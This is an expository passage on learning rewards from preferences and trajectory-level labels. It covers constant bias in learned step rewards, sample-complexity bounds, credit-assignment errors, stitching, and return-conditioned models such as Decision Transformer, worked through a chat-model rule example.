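An especially harmful error in a learned reward function is a constant added to every step. It doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length, so the data leave it undetermined. If the best reply at each turn scored 0.25 instead of 0, twenty extra turns would be worth 5 points, as much as the heavy rule. If it scored −0.25, a policy would gain by ending the conversation early.

Knox and colleagues observed this bias in small grid worlds. They compared agents that maximised the sum of the learned scores with agents that picked the highest-scoring action at each step. The two types performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which type would do better if they knew whether going round in a loop could earn a positive total and whether the best behaviour was to finish the task. Adding steps with zero reward after the end of each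 episode moved the best scores closer to 0 and reduced the problem.

They also reinterpret how developers train chat models. Systems such as Sparrow and the original ChatGPT learned a score for a single reply and maximised it without considering later turns. This ignores most of the conversation if the score is an ordinary reward, but is correct if the score is an optimal advantage. The code is the same in both cases. The advantage interpretation requires raters to judge a reply by where it leaves the conversation, and the experiments with the van don't establish that they do this for chat.

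### The cost of one label per trajectory

If a developer judges each trajectory only once, the training algorithm has to work out which steps mattered. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this needn't be much harder than learning from a reward at every step. They fit step rewards whose sums match the trajectory scores as closely as possible. With $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most of the order of

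$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The number $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the evaluated policy takes some action in some state and how often the policy that produced the data does.

A rare behaviour matters because of its effect on coverage. If the behaviour appears in 1% of cases in the data and the new policy always shows it, $C$ is at least 100. For a behaviour that appears half the time, $C$ would be 2, so by this bound the rare behaviour takes 50 times as many trajectories to evaluate with the same precision. The bound is an upper limit, so the real difference may be smaller.

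The proof's main achievement is that $C$ compares single steps instead of whole trajectories. If the policy has to show the behaviour at each of 20 steps, a ratio of 100 per step becomes $100^{20}=10^{40}$ over the whole trajectory. Comparing single steps helps only if different histories lead to the same state, as they do for a van on a grid. In a conversation, the state normally includes everything said before, so the ratio at the last step is as large as the ratio for the whole trajectory. A reward model that generalises between similar conversations may not need such coverage, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

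Jia and colleagues also show that when developers derive step rewards from outcomes, the advantage function of any policy can serve as the reward, but using the expected total reward from a step onwards can lead to a worse policy. This may be because later points are counted more often. If every turn's score includes all the points still to come, a point earned at turn 20 counts 20 times and a point earned at turn 1 counts once.

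Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more precisely how much data is needed when learning from a fixed dataset. With good coverage, coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best total reward takes about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories of length $H$, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is one more factor of $H$ than with a reward for every step. Their hardest case has only two actions and no randomness in how the state changes, so the extra factor comes entirely from combining the rewards into one number. The amount of data needed grows with $H$ at the same rate when learning from comparisons between trajectories.

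These results assume that a trajectory's value is the sum of its step rewards. Ren and Xie prove that if a trajectory of $H$ steps counts as a success only when every step succeeds, any method may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, which is about a million for 20 steps. A rule such as "never reveal the user's address" has this form when the grader gives one verdict per conversation. The worst case is like having an even chance of failing at every step. But if a policy succeeds 95% of the time at each of 20 independent steps, 36% of its trajectories succeed, which gives a method many successes to learn from.

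When the model collects its own data, as in GRPO, it also has to discover the good behaviour. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that does this efficiently under assumptions about coverage and about which functions the model can represent. It also constructs a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes takes exponentially more samples than learning from step rewards as the number of reward parameters grows.

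The algorithm updates its estimates of the rewards and the best policy together. Fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail completely, because errors in the model may stop the policy from collecting the data that would correct them. This could happen with the heavily weighted rule. If no response in the early data meets it, the fitted model may give the behaviour no value and will then not steer the policy towards it.

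### Errors in inferred step rewards

Even with good coverage, step rewards inferred from comparisons can be misleading. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) plots the inferred rewards for a robot closing a box. They were almost flat across each clip, while the true reward changed considerably at key moments.

The sum in the Bradley–Terry formula explains much of this. A comparison affects every step of the preferred trajectory equally, so it doesn't show which step was decisive. If one conversation beats another by 5 points because of a single statement of confidence, a reward model can fit that result just as well by giving each of the 20 turns an extra 0.25. Only many varied comparisons can rule this out. Training also pushes the two scores apart less strongly as the preferred trajectory's lead grows. With a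 lead of three points, the push is about a tenth as strong as with none, although Gao and colleagues describe it as stopping once the preferred trajectory is ahead.

Their remedy uses demonstrations by an expert. For each step in a clip, they find the most similar step in a demonstration and measure its distance $d_t$. The step's weight in the sum is then

$$w_t=\frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{u}e^{-d_u/\tau}},$$

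where a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the steps closest to the demonstration. With one demonstration and 100 comparisons, the success rate on closing the box was 46.8%, compared with 1.6% for a standard reward model. The method had the highest success rate on six of eight tasks, and again on six of eight with 200 comparisons. Several of the leads were smaller than the variation between runs, and the competing methods in this comparison learned from preferences alone.

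These weights could dilute a violation of a heavily weighted rule. A turn at which the model fails to state its confidence is unlike the demonstration, so it gets little weight. If 19 turns are at a distance of 0.2, the failed turn is at 1.2 and $\tau$ is 0.5, the failed turn gets 0.7% of the weight instead of an equal share of 5%. The method emphasises good steps, even though a single bad step can make a trajectory lose.

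*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example of what can happen when a policy trusts inferred step rewards. An agent can reach a good end state by a safe route. It can also go through a junction, but in the data, every agent that did so from the same starting point ended badly. Agents that reached the junction from a different starting point ended well. The true reward for the final step of their route is 2, but the reward model estimates 3.

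A standard learner joins the two halves because going through the junction and then to the good end state now has the highest estimated total. Nobody had rated this combination, and it is worse than the safe route. Joining pieces of different trajectories is called stitching, and it is useful when the rewards are right. A policy that combined a statement of confidence from one response with good formatting from another would be doing much the same thing.

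### Asking for a high score

Some methods avoid maximising a reward and instead treat the score as part of the input. Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, is the best-known example. As Tu and colleagues explain, it represents a trajectory as a sequence of states, actions and returns-to-go, where the return-to-go is the reward still to come:

$$G_t=\sum_{u\ge t} r_u.$$

During training, the model learns to predict each action from what came before it and from $G_t$. It learns to imitate bad trajectories as well as good ones, but it also learns which score goes with each. To use the model, the developer sets a high initial $G$ and subtracts each reward as the model earns it. If $G$ starts at 25 and the first turn earns 1 point, the second turn starts with $G$ at 24.

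Quark (2022) and SteerLM (2023) later applied this approach to language models. Quark sorts responses into bands by reward, trains the model with a label for each response's band, then prompts it with the label for the top band. SteerLM uses a separate value for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and humour, so users can choose a combination.

Conditioning on a single total score already has a surprising effect in the running example. The table shows what a collection of 100,000 responses would contain.

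| Total score | Responses with that score | Share that meet the heavy rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4,468 | 3% |
| 9 | 1,172 | 17% |
| 10 | 343 | 72% |
| 11 | 205 | 100% |
| 15 | 1 | 100% |

A response can't score above 10 without following the heavy rule, because the light rules add up to only 10 points. A model that had learned these distributions perfectly would therefore state its confidence every time it was asked for a score of 11. By comparison, the first small update on the weighted sum raised the behaviour only from 1% to about 1.5%. But the model would have to learn the difference between scores of 8 and 11 from very few examples, and a request for a 9 would mostly produce responses that don't state confidence.

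### Eleven labels instead of one sum

If each rule has its own label, the developer can request the heavily weighted behaviour directly. Following the light rules can't make up for breaking the heavy one, because the request specifies both. The weight of 5 isn't used in training. The developer instead sets priorities in the request, for example by requiring the heavy rule and leaving some light rules unspecified.

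The shortage of examples remains. Of 100,000 responses, about 1,000 meet the heavy rule, about 55 of those also meet at least eight light rules, and only one meets all eleven rules. If the developer asks for all eleven, the model has to combine what it learned about each label separately. This may work well when the rules are independent. But if stating confidence pushes an answer over the length limit, the request may describe a response that is absent from the training data and that the model can't write. A weighted sum would at least define which rule should take priority.

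Rarity also makes the heavy label harder to learn. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual response. Knowing a rule's label in advance can reduce this loss by at most the entropy of the rule's scores, which is 0.056 for the heavy rule and about twelve times as much, 0.69, for a light one. The model may therefore largely ignore the heavy label because it seldom matters, so dilution can occur here too.

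Developers can counter this by training more often on examples with the heavily weighted behaviour. As with extra preference pairs, this doesn't bias the result as long as they select examples only by prompt and labels. Repeating the same 1,000 responses many times could make the model memorise them, so new examples would be better.

Wrong labels limit how often a trained model will show the behaviour when asked. If the grader wrongly passes 1% of failures, about half the passes on the heavily weighted rule are false, so even a model that learned from these data perfectly would show the behaviour only about half the time.

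A model conditioned on score can also learn to repeat lucky choices. In the example where the gamble wins 9 or loses 10, every trajectory that scored 9 includes the gamble. A model conditioned on a score of 9 would therefore always gamble, although the safe action is better on average.

### Conditioning and value-based learning

Tu and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated robots, using step rewards inferred from human comparisons. One method, IQL, learned the value of actions and favoured the best ones. The other was a Decision Transformer. The researchers' own method, DTR, starts mostly with imitation conditioned on the score and gradually gives more influence to learned values. Higher scores are better:

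| Method | Walking and running (9 datasets) | Handling objects (6 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned values (IQL) | 73.3 | 38.1 |
| Conditioning on the score (Decision Transformer) | 67.5 | 41.3 |
| Both (DTR) | 82.9 | 49.1 |

Neither approach was consistently better. The conditioned model did worse than IQL on walking and running, where IQL may have benefited from stitching together good pieces of mediocre trajectories. DTR, which combines the two approaches, did best, although part of its lead came from a better way of normalising the inferred rewards. Without that normalisation, its average for walking and running fell to 80.3.

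The comparison uses one learned reward and measures overall performance, so it doesn't isolate how conditioning affects which behaviours a model acquires. A direct test for the heavy rule would use the same responses and the same eleven rule scores for both methods, train one model on the weighted sum and another on the labels, and count how often each model states its confidence. It should also check whether the responses that state confidence follow the light rules, since a conditioned model could produce the rare behaviour on request and still fail to combine it with the others.
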